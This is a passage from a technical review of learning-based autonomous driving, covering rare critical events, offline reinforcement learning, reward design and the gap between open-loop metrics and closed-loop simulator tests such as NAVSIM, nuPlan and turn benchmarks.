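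Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained small vision-language models on accident videos to explain what would have prevented the accident and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. The explanations mostly made the models more cautious. One model's accuracy rose from 22% to 46% in cases that called for a stop, but fell from 59% to 45% in cases where it should have kept going. Masking an object that had caused the accident changed the decision about as often as masking one that had not.

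### The curse of rarity

A log without misleading cues could still contain too few dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

A log of 115,000 hours, about the size of the one NVIDIA used for Alpamayo 2, covers 3.45 million miles at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* puts the average distance between crashes for conventional cars at about 500,000 miles, so the log would contain about seven crashes. At ten decisions a second, it contains 4.1 billion decision points. If the five seconds before each crash are useful, the crashes supply about 350 useful decision points, or one in 12 million.

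Even those 350 are poor material for behaviour cloning if the recorded driver caused the crash, because the policy would learn to repeat the mistake. Near misses, in which the driver avoided a crash, are more useful. The 2022 preprint of Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* argues that learning from rewards and penalties needs both kinds of event. It gives one in a million as an example of how rare critical data might be. At that rate, the log would contain about 4,100 useful moments, or some 80 five-second events, which would have to cover cyclists, lorries, children, darkness and rain.

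Liu and Feng also argue that the rare examples get lost in the noise when training estimates each change to the weights from a batch. Let $p$ be the share of critical examples. Suppose that the ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that a single example pulls on the weights about equally hard whether it is critical or not. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

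where $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the estimate from the full batch, and $\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$ is the variance when the ordinary examples in that batch count as zero. With $p$ at one in a million, the full batch gives at least a million times the variance. Averaging over more examples reduces variance in proportion to their number, so a developer who kept the ordinary examples would need about a million times as many for the same precision. (Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in $1/p$. The variance itself grows in proportion to $1/p$.)

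For behaviour cloning, a factor of a million is probably too high. Early in training, the updates from ordinary examples don't cancel out, because they teach the policy to steer and brake. Later they roughly cancel out, but by then the policy predicts these examples well, so each one changes the weights only slightly. Useful examples are scarce under either assumption.

Liu and Feng say that existing methods for showing a model rare examples more often can usually handle imbalances of only up to about 1,000 to one. They suggest collecting or generating more rare events, building models that generalise better from few examples, and keeping the car out of danger. Each approach has drawbacks. For example, a world model trained on ordinary logs may fail to generate crashes, and a safer fleet records fewer critical events per mile.

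### Widening the coverage of demonstrations in CARLA

In a simulator, a developer can choose what the log contains. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained an early policy on about seven minutes of manual driving. It followed the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. For the final version, a program checked whether a car could turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction from each possible starting point on the map. It then had CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds at a time and kept only the recordings that added a manoeuvre still needed. Each drive began up to 25 cm off its normal starting line and up to three degrees off its heading, so the recordings included small corrections.

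This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours. Even then, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking, because a car spends most of a 30-second drive approaching or leaving the junction. The policy's error on held-out right turns was about twice its error on straight driving.

Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision on both recorded and held-out routes. It could also drive in a town that the recordings did not cover, and it sometimes returned to its lane after deviations much larger than those in the recordings. These are observations without counts of completed routes or recoveries. Kieto did not compare narrow and wide coverage at equal log size, so the improvement may have come from more data. The experiment included no other traffic, so it provides no evidence about near misses.

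The recordings may also contain a misleading cue. The simulator drew route markers on the road, and these were visible to the camera both while the autopilot was recording and while the policy was driving. The policy may have learned to follow the markers, which a real road would not have.

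## Offline reinforcement learning from driving logs

Behaviour cloning treats the recorded driver's actions as correct. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed log, but it scores what happened after each action and trains the policy to choose actions that lead to high scores. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the method as one in which the policy doesn't act until training is over, so training never shows the results of the policy's own choices.

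The developer writes a reward function, a formula that a computer uses to score every step of the log. It might give one point for each 10 metres of progress and deduct points for harsh braking. Cloning copies a driver who brakes late behind a parked van as faithfully as one who slows early, but a reward function can give the late braking a lower score.

But a reward can only score events in the log. If a developer sets a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and no recorded driver hit one, the penalty never applies and has no effect on training.

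### The value of an action

Most of these methods estimate an action value, written $Q$. It is the total reward to expect if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ again gives later steps slightly less weight. Q-learning estimates the value of the best possible driving from single recorded steps. If the driver took action $a$ in situation $s$, earned reward $r$ and ended up in situation $s'$, the training target for $Q(s,a)$ is

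$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a driver brakes gently behind a stopped van, for a reward of −0.1, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 4. With $\gamma=0.95$, the target is −0.1 + 0.95 × 4 = 3.7. If the network's current estimate is 3, training raises it towards 3.7.

Repeating these updates over the whole log spreads the effect of an outcome to earlier actions. A penalty for a near miss first lowers the value of the action just before it, then the value of the action before that. If two recorded drives pass through similar situations and one continues better, the maximum in the update uses the better continuation to value the earlier actions in both drives. A policy can therefore combine the good parts of different drives, which plain cloning cannot do.

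### Why the maximum picks out overestimates

The maximum ranges over every action the car could take in $s'$, but the log contains only the one the driver took. The network estimates the values of the other actions by extrapolating from what drivers did in similar situations, and some of these estimates are too high.

Suppose ten unlogged actions each have a true value of 0, and the network estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. If the log also contains an action with a true value of 1, and the network estimates it correctly, there is still an 82% chance that at least one of the unlogged actions will get a higher estimate.

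The error then spreads, because the inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the previous step. If this happened in every situation, the average overestimate $b$ would grow until $b=\gamma(b+1.54)$, which gives about 29 for $\gamma=0.95$. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are neither independent nor equally large everywhere. Still, *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) notes that compounding overestimates can make training collapse completely.

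A policy that learns by driving would try an action it overvalues, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained on a fixed log can't correct its estimates this way. More recordings of the same kind of driving don't provide this correction either, because they mostly improve the estimates for actions that drivers already take.

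### Keeping the policy near the log

Behaviour regularisation adds cloning back into the objective. In the version that Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, training looks for the policy

$$\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $\lambda$ sets how much the value estimate counts. With $\lambda=0$ this is plain cloning. If the estimated value rises with slope $q$ as the action moves away from the recorded one, the best compromise is to move by $\lambda q/2$. The formula limits how far the policy strays, but it does so equally whether the slope reflects a real improvement or an error in the network.

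Conservative Q-learning changes the value estimates instead. One version from Kumar and colleagues trains $Q$ by

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the ordinary update towards the target. In this version, $y$ uses the action that the current policy would choose in $s'$, and training has already steered that policy towards actions with high estimated values. In the bracket, the log of the sum is a smoothed maximum, so minimising it lowers the estimated values of whichever actions look best. The term after it raises the values of the actions that the recorded drivers chose, where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is how often they chose each one. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

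If there are only two actions, a logged one valued at 1 and an unlogged one valued at 1.5, the bracketed term lowers the unlogged value and raises the logged value, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.62$\alpha$. The last term keeps the logged value near its observed outcome, but the log has no data to counteract the decrease in the unlogged value.

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers only situations in the log, and the derivation assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in each of them, which is not true of any driving log. The researchers also note that the policy may still meet unfamiliar situations once in use. For example, the theorem does not cover a car that is 80 centimetres off its line, in a position where no driver was recorded.

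A drawback of this caution is that both methods discourage emergency braking as well as reckless swerving, because drivers rarely do either.

### Cloning against conservative Q-learning on Waymo's logs

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained both kinds of policy on about 200,000 traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each nine seconds long with ten steps a second. The policies received the positions of nearby road users and lane lines instead of images, and output acceleration and steering. The best cloned policy and the conservative one shared a transformer architecture. The two simpler clones used plain feed-forward networks, one of which received the whole scene as a single list of numbers. Guillen-Perez then had each policy drive through 1,000 unseen scenarios in a simulator.

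| Policy | Success | Collision | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, single list | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, separate inputs | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The gap is large, but the absolute figures are poor. A thousand nine-second scenarios total two and a half hours of driving, so 41 collisions amount to one every 3.7 minutes. In at least 41% of its runs, the conservative policy did not succeed, crash or leave the road. All the policies also received ten points from the path that the recorded driver was about to take. The comparison is fair because they all had this help, but the points reveal part of the solution, since they may already lead around an obstacle.

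The cloned policies were also weak baselines because they minimised squared error, which averages between passing on the left and passing on the right. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) started from a much stronger clone, a diffusion model that can represent both options, and trained on logs from the nuPlan benchmark. On the benchmark's hard test set, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, cloning scored 68.2 out of 100 and offline reinforcement learning scored 70.1. When the traffic didn't react, the scores were 78.4 and 78.8.

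Selim and colleagues blame part of the remaining error on other drivers' reactions. Drivers in the log may often cut into gaps, but mostly when the driver behind was already slowing. Their method therefore estimates how probable the other road users' recorded movements would be if the car had taken the new path. If the driver behind slowed in 80% of gentle merges but only 10% of abrupt ones, replacing a gentle merge with an abrupt one would produce a shift of log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Training penalises shifts above a set tolerance. This raised the score in reactive traffic to 72.9 and left the other score at 78.3. The policy also drove a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but the paper presents that trial only as qualitative evidence.

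A driving policy with a good average score can still drive badly on some attempts. When Fujimoto and Gu tested offline-trained policies on simulated robots, the worst of ten attempts often scored far below the average, even though training had finished. A policy trained by interaction varied little between attempts. The offline-trained policies' performance could also depend on exactly when training stopped.

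### A camera policy trained on simulated crashes

Recorded crashes are scarce, so Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, generated some in simulation. They added random noise to the paths of cloned policies and ran them in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that re-renders street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They then trained only on these stored drives, so the method is offline even though the data do not come from human driving.

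The policy takes camera images and the car's own motion as input and picks one of 4,096 candidate paths. The reward deducts 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road or route, and a smaller amount for straying from a human-like path. The cloning term uses a path interpolated between the nearest recorded human paths as the expert's answer, because copying the noisy drivers would mean copying their crashes.

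Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the policies in closed loop on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 hazardous ones, in which another vehicle cuts in, approaches head-on or blocks the lane. UniAD, VAD and VADv2 are published models trained by imitation. The other rows list versions of VADv2.

| Policy | Collisions, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Collisions, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 61.3% | 57.4% | 83.0% |
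| VAD | 67.2% | 55.8% | 83.1% |
| VADv2 | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Cloning the interpolated expert, no reward | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline, cloning the noisy drivers | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline, interpolated expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| Offline, interpolated expert, half random data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

In the hazardous scenes, most of the improvement over VADv2 came from better demonstrations. The interpolated expert alone cut the collision rate from 65.9% to 38.2%, and adding the reward lowered it by another eight points. The reward contributed more in ordinary scenes. Removing the cloning term raised the collision rate in the hazardous scenes to 87.3%, as expected from the argument about overestimates.

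The last row shows that the results depend heavily on which policy generated the data. When half the drives came from a policy that chose paths at random, the trained policy got further in ordinary traffic but failed to stop for hazards. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that driving straight on looks good compared with so many random swerves. They compared 21 data mixtures on the same two sets of scenes used for the headline results, so the best mixture may have won partly by chance. The policy trained on that mixture still crashed in half of the ordinary scenes.

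### Judging a new policy from an old log

Both studies needed a simulator to find out how well their policies drove. Off-policy evaluation tries to do without one, by estimating from a log of one policy's driving how another policy would have fared. The usual approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded events that the new policy would bring about more often. In the form that Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use,

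$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim q}\big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big],\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{q(s,a)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the new policy's expected total reward, $q(s,a)$ is the share of the log spent taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share that the new policy would spend there.

Suppose recorded drivers changed lanes to pass a cyclist 1% of the time and squeezed past the other 99%, and a new policy does each half the time. To estimate the new policy's near-miss rate from these records, each lane change must count 50 times and each squeeze about half a time. About ten of every 1,000 recorded passes are lane changes, and those ten carry half the weight in the estimate. One chance near miss among them would add five percentage points to the estimated rate.

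Li and colleagues measure the mismatch by summing $d^\pi(s,a)^2/q(s,a)$ over all situations and actions, and their bound on the squared error is proportional to that sum divided by the number of recorded drives. The sum here is about 25, so the 1,000 recorded passes give an estimate about as accurate as roughly 40 passes driven by the new policy would. If no recorded driver had ever changed lanes, $q$ would be zero for lane changes and the weight would be undefined, however many more recordings of the same drivers were added.

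Another form of importance sampling multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along a drive. If the new policy is twice as likely as the recorded driver to take each of ten successive actions, that stretch gets a weight of 1,024. If the recorded drivers are human, the developer first has to estimate their action probabilities. The method also assumes that the log records everything that influenced both the driver's choice and its outcome, such as a pedestrian waving the car on. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out that this assumption can't be tested from the data.

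Using a learned $Q$ to evaluate the policy brings back the extrapolation problem. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) reports that even value networks newly trained on held-out data became unreliable once the policy differed slightly from the logged behavior.

Li and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a limited number of new trials, focused on actions that the new policy takes often and the log covers poorly. This gave better estimates than other ways of choosing trials, including in a driving task built from Waymo logs. On a public road, however, these trials are dangerous because the car must do things that recorded drivers seldom or never did. Simulated trials avoid that danger, but a learned world model can replace the simulator only where its own training data cover the action.

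### Who writes the reward

The developer usually chooses the reward, though passengers, cyclists and residents also have a stake in the result. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used nine published driving rewards to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. This mistake is easy to make because points for progress can outweigh a collision penalty. If a reward gives one point per 10 metres and deducts 100 for a collision, a car that crashes after five kilometres still finishes 400 points ahead of the parked car.

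By the researchers' rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would score a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager above one that never set off. All eight teams that described their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy drove acceptably. This can hide faults that appear only in traffic the team didn't try.

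A score based on human judgment can still miss bad driving. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score based on human raters' preferred paths that checks the car's position only three and five seconds ahead. A policy could stray between those points without lowering its score, so the training version checks every second.

Leaving something out of the reward can make a policy worse at it. Noguchi and Yamamoto included no penalty for jerky motion, and their policy drove less smoothly than the imitation models. The reward that Guillen-Perez used has more serious omissions. It rewards progress along the route and comfort, and includes a penalty when the car is less than 2.5 seconds from hitting a vehicle ahead, but it has no term for pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles from the side or red lights. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian loses points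 for progress and comfort and gains none for safety. Only the part of training that pulls the policy towards the recorded drivers, who did brake, counteracts this.

A penalty for passing pedestrians too fast and too close would apply to many ordinary recordings, so the policy could learn from it even if the log contains no pedestrian collisions.

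## Testing on recorded frames and testing in closed loop

A low training loss or a well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee safe driving, so developers test the finished policy separately. Open-loop tests are the easiest to run. Closed-loop tests in a simulator are more realistic, but the simulator adds its own errors.

### Distance from the recorded path

Displacement error is the distance between the positions a policy plans and those the recorded driver reached. If the policy plans positions $p_1,\dots,p_H$ and the driver was at $q_1,\dots,q_H$ at the same moments, the average displacement error is

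$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\lVert p_k-q_k\rVert$$

Measuring the distance between a policy's planned path and the recorded driver's path needs no simulator and gives the same result every time, so a developer can quickly see whether a new version imitates drivers worse than the previous one. It can't show whether an unusual plan is dangerous. A policy that passes a parked van on the left gets an error of several metres if the recorded driver passed on the right, even if both sides were clear. Like any open-loop measure, it also can't reveal compounding error.

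A policy can score well on recorded frames with little driving skill. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that had no camera or lidar input and extrapolated the car's own motion. On nuScenes, a set of 20-second street scenes that many researchers used for this test, its average error was about 20% lower than that of methods that used those sensors.

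That network also received the car's past path. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed this input and left only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". The average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, which both used cameras as well as motion data. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.03 metres for a version of UniAD without motion data.

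The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. The same researchers found that blanking all of VAD's cameras hardly changed its plans, while changing its speed input changed them a great deal. Cercola and colleagues later found a similar dependence in Alpamayo 1.5. Displacement error did not show that the blind network's plans hit the kerb more often than UniAD's, in 2.9% of cases against 1.6%.

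### Scoring a four-second plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that scores what would happen if the car followed the plan. The policy sees one recorded moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

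- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't.
- EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC is 1 unless the car comes within a set time of a collision.
- C is 1 if acceleration stays within comfortable limits.

A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress gets 4 of the 5 points for progress. If it is also safe and comfortable, it gets all 5 points for safety and both points for comfort, so it scores 11/12, or 0.92. If one corner of the car leaves the road, the score is zero.

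The benchmark leaves out scenes where holding a constant speed and heading is good enough, so that policies that ignore the surroundings don't score well. That strategy scores 79% on the full dataset but about 21% on the filtered test set. A network that receives only the car's motion and a navigation goal scores 66%, policies with cameras score about 84%, and the recorded human driver scores 95%.

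Testing a single plan doesn't show what the policy does after its first mistake. The second version of NAVSIM partly addresses this with images generated in advance from positions near where the human driver was four seconds later. The policy makes a new plan from each image, although none of these views results from its own driving. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the views closest to where the first plan ended count most, and the result is multiplied by the first plan's score. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the method, reports a strong correlation with eight-second closed-loop tests that call the planner six times as often.

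### Which offline scores predict closed-loop driving

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with traffic that reacts. The models ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Displacement error did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance among seven models.

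The collision part of the NAVSIM score was a poor predictor by itself (0.45), probably because all eight models avoided collisions in at least about 98% of scenes. Progress was a better predictor (0.83). One model, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but that is doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the models that beat it on Bench2Drive.

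In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used a much larger sample of 82 models, which varied widely in quality. They created the models by changing the network, inputs and training time of one design, and in some cases by randomly switching off part of the network while it drove. Each model drove long routes in CARLA and received a driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

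Two measures from an earlier study correlated poorly with that score. One sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts disagreements with the expert (correlation 0.22). The other counts steering errors that are large relative to the expert's steering angle (0.56). NAVSIM's score also predicted closed-loop performance less well in CARLA than in nuPlan, the simulator its developers used.

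Aich and colleagues improved on earlier measures by giving more weight to errors the policy makes when its output is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off, and the more its outputs vary, the more the error counts. This measure had a correlation of 0.69, against about 0.61 for the best earlier one. Estimating uncertainty from several separate models raised the correlation to 0.80.

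Even so, a correlation of 0.69 accounts for just under half of the variation in driving score. The measure also has tuned weights, which give it an advantage over fixed formulas. It would give the least weight to a policy's confident mistakes, although these may be the most dangerous. The real-world tests used a small indoor robot and a radio-controlled car. On the car's longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than the weighted version.

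### Driving through replayed traffic

In nuPlan, the policy drives for 15 seconds and replans as it goes. It receives exact positions instead of images, so the test covers planning but not perception. Other vehicles either replay the log or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. IDM can also drive the tested car.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners with better open-loop scores on nuPlan tended to drive worse. The open-loop score is based on displacement and heading errors over eight seconds, and all scores are out of 100.

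| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, learned later path) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and so got a poor open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

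PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. It is PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The correction doubles the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but doesn't change how the car drives, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path.

Closed-loop driving exposes this kind of drift, but tests with replayed traffic can still produce misleading results. Lane changes, like early braking, can cause false crashes. In an example from *LitSim* (2024), the tested car changes lanes on a motorway and a replayed car drives into it, though a real driver could have slowed down.

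A false pass is harder to notice. If an oncoming driver in the log slowed down because the recorded car was already turning left, the replayed driver slows at the same moment whatever the tested car does. A policy that turns without checking for oncoming traffic may therefore get across safely every time. Wang and colleagues also describe a car cutting in with very little room. The replayed driver carries on as recorded, but a real one might brake suddenly or swerve.

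*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested a cloned planner modelled on ChauffeurNet in replayed traffic, and then in traffic controlled by a neural network that reacts to the tested car. The planner had 60 rear-end collisions in the replayed traffic and 2 in the reactive traffic. Some of the 60 were false, because the planner was only driving slightly slower than the recorded car. In others, the planner had failed to set off at a green light, a real fault that the replay test counted as a rear-end collision.

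Cases in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124, more than the missing rear-end collisions could explain. In some of them, the planner was waiting for neighbouring cars to move first. Replay hid this fault because those cars always moved as they had in the log. But the simulated drivers, also trained by cloning, tended to wait for others too, so the simulator may have caused some of these standstills.

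Reactive traffic is not always more accurate. In the nuPlan table, the recorded human drive's score drops from 94 to 80 when other vehicles follow IDM, probably because the human's path no longer suits the traffic around it. The reactive version also leaves pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths because their behaviour is hard to model, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains. NAVSIM avoids many false crashes by not counting rear-end collisions against the tested car, but this leaves needless braking largely unpenalized.

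### Ordinary turns in reconstructed scenes

The most realistic of these tests also simulate the camera images. Software reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from a driving log, and the simulator renders the view from wherever the policy has driven the car. In *RealEngine* (2025), models scored lower when they drove this way than when they committed to a single plan.

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used three such simulators to test whether leading models can make an ordinary left or right turn. They chose 269 turns that human drivers had made in the logs: 57 in AlpaSim, 113 in Odyssey and 99 in HUGSIM. Each HUGSIM turn has eight slightly different starts. A turn fails if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure.

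Of the six released models tested, four planned turns well on NAVSIM. Their plans succeeded on 86–95% of 2,406 samples in which the recorded driver turned by at least 30 degrees. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, these four models passed 36% of the turns on average, the same as the average for all six.

| Model | Home simulator | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | none | 4% | 9% | 57% |
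| AutoVLA | none | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | HUGSIM | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | HUGSIM | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | AlpaSim | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | AlpaSim | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| The researchers' own policy | AlpaSim | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | | 100% | 89% | 88% |

A model's home simulator is one that its developers trained it on or reported results for. The Odyssey figures include turns the car never reached, often because it had made a mistake at an earlier junction. Even with those turns excluded, no released model passed half of its Odyssey turns.

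NAVSIM makes turning look easy for three reasons. In about half of its samples the car is already mid-turn, so the policy only has to continue the turn. The navigation command, which comes from the recorded future, gives the right direction 97% of the time. And a plan that goes straight on at the start of a turn rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as one that turns.

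Replayed traffic explains few of the closed-loop failures. At-fault collisions with other vehicles account for about a tenth of them, and in most of the rest the car leaves the road, stalls or misses the turn. Rendering errors don't seem to be the main cause either, at least for garage. Its plans were as good on rendered images as on real ones at positions from the log, but rendered images may be worse further from the recorded path.

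### Small heading errors inside the junction

The eight starts on HUGSIM show that small differences at the start can decide whether a turn succeeds. For most models, 23% to 41% of turns passed from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, the cars that later failed were mostly similar to those that passed. Inside the junction, the failing cars' headings drifted away from the human path.

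To test whether heading mattered, the researchers took turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. For each model, one direction of rotation was harmful:

- garage failed 3 of 17 turns.
- The researchers' own policy failed 5 of 27.
- WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44.

Rotating the car the other way caused no failures. As a control, shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. The shift is a much milder disturbance than the rotation, because an uncorrected 4° heading error moves the car 35 cm sideways within five metres. The control therefore doesn't show that heading matters more than position.

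The opposite experiment is more convincing. On failed turns, the researchers rotated each new plan by the amount the car's heading differed from the human path, typically one or two degrees. This made 36 of the 71 turns succeed, compared with only three when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. The result shows that many failed plans needed only a small correction in the right direction, although the method can't be used in service, where there is no human path for comparison.

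This is compounding error in a place where the policy can't recover. On Odyssey, four of the models completed 87–91% of straight stretches of similar length, so they can usually correct drift on a straight road.

### Training a policy to turn

Gao and colleagues then built their own policy by retraining only 5% of the weights in openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping model not designed for junctions. The original model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns, and retraining it on human driving logs raised that to 51%.

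The next stage used DAgger, in which the policy drives and a teacher labels the situations it reaches. The teacher, a program with access to the map, supplied a path back to the lane. The pass rate rose to 76%. Over both stages, it also rose in the two simulators not used for training, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

DAgger accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers left out the examples labelled in situations the policy itself had reached, the pass rate fell by 9 points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM. The last stage had added 25 points on AlpaSim, so other changes, perhaps including longer training, probably contributed too. Speed rules added in the same stage improved the overall AlpaSim score but made no detectable difference to the turns.

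Small errors at junctions caused many failures, so the researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions, labelled the path back and trained the policy on these recoveries. The retrained policy completed 23 of 27 turns after such a push, compared with 14 for a control version that trained equally long without new data. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the control in any simulator, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

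Part of the problem was that the policy had learned to rely on its route input to find the way back, and Odyssey supplies a rough route that can lie metres outside the lane at corners. When the researchers distorted the route during training to discourage this reliance, the policy's pass rate on Odyssey turns rose by 8 or 9 percentage points. But the control, when trained for just as long, gained about 5 points with no new data, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

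### How much depends on the simulator

The five models with a home simulator passed 64% of the turns there and 36% in the other two simulators. A model may do well in its home simulator because its developers chose the version that scored best there, or because its cameras and route format match the simulator's. The researchers often had to write the software that connected models to a simulator other than their own, and some mismatches remained. A low score in another simulator therefore reflects both the policy and the way it was connected.

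The controller that follows the plan also affects the result. In a test on 12 Odyssey turns that a policy had completed cleanly, the same policy completed only six after the simulator's controller was replaced with one like AlpaSim's.

HUGSIM's 99 turns are at just 22 places, so the test could reliably tell the models apart in only 4 of the 21 pairs. The rotation and correction experiments covered three models, and most of the recovery experiments used a single training run. The human figures come from replaying recorded drives, which can't react to the vehicles that HUGSIM adds. Over HUGSIM's full scenarios, the replayed drives score 0.88 out of 1 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them.

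## Training on the states the policy reaches by itself

A policy trained only on recorded drives has seen few recoveries from mistakes like its own, so developers can add such recoveries during training. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Karkus and colleagues at NVIDIA, sorts the methods by three choices. The first is whether the unfamiliar positions come from altered recordings or from the policy's own driving. The second is whether real roads, a simulator or a learned world model supplies the response to the car's actions. The third is whether the policy learns from correct answers, from rewards or from both.

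### Altering the recordings

The easiest method is to alter the car's position in the recording. For example, a program moves the car half a metre to the left at one moment, turns it by two degrees, and draws a smooth path back to where the driver was a few seconds later. The policy is then trained to follow that path from the altered position.

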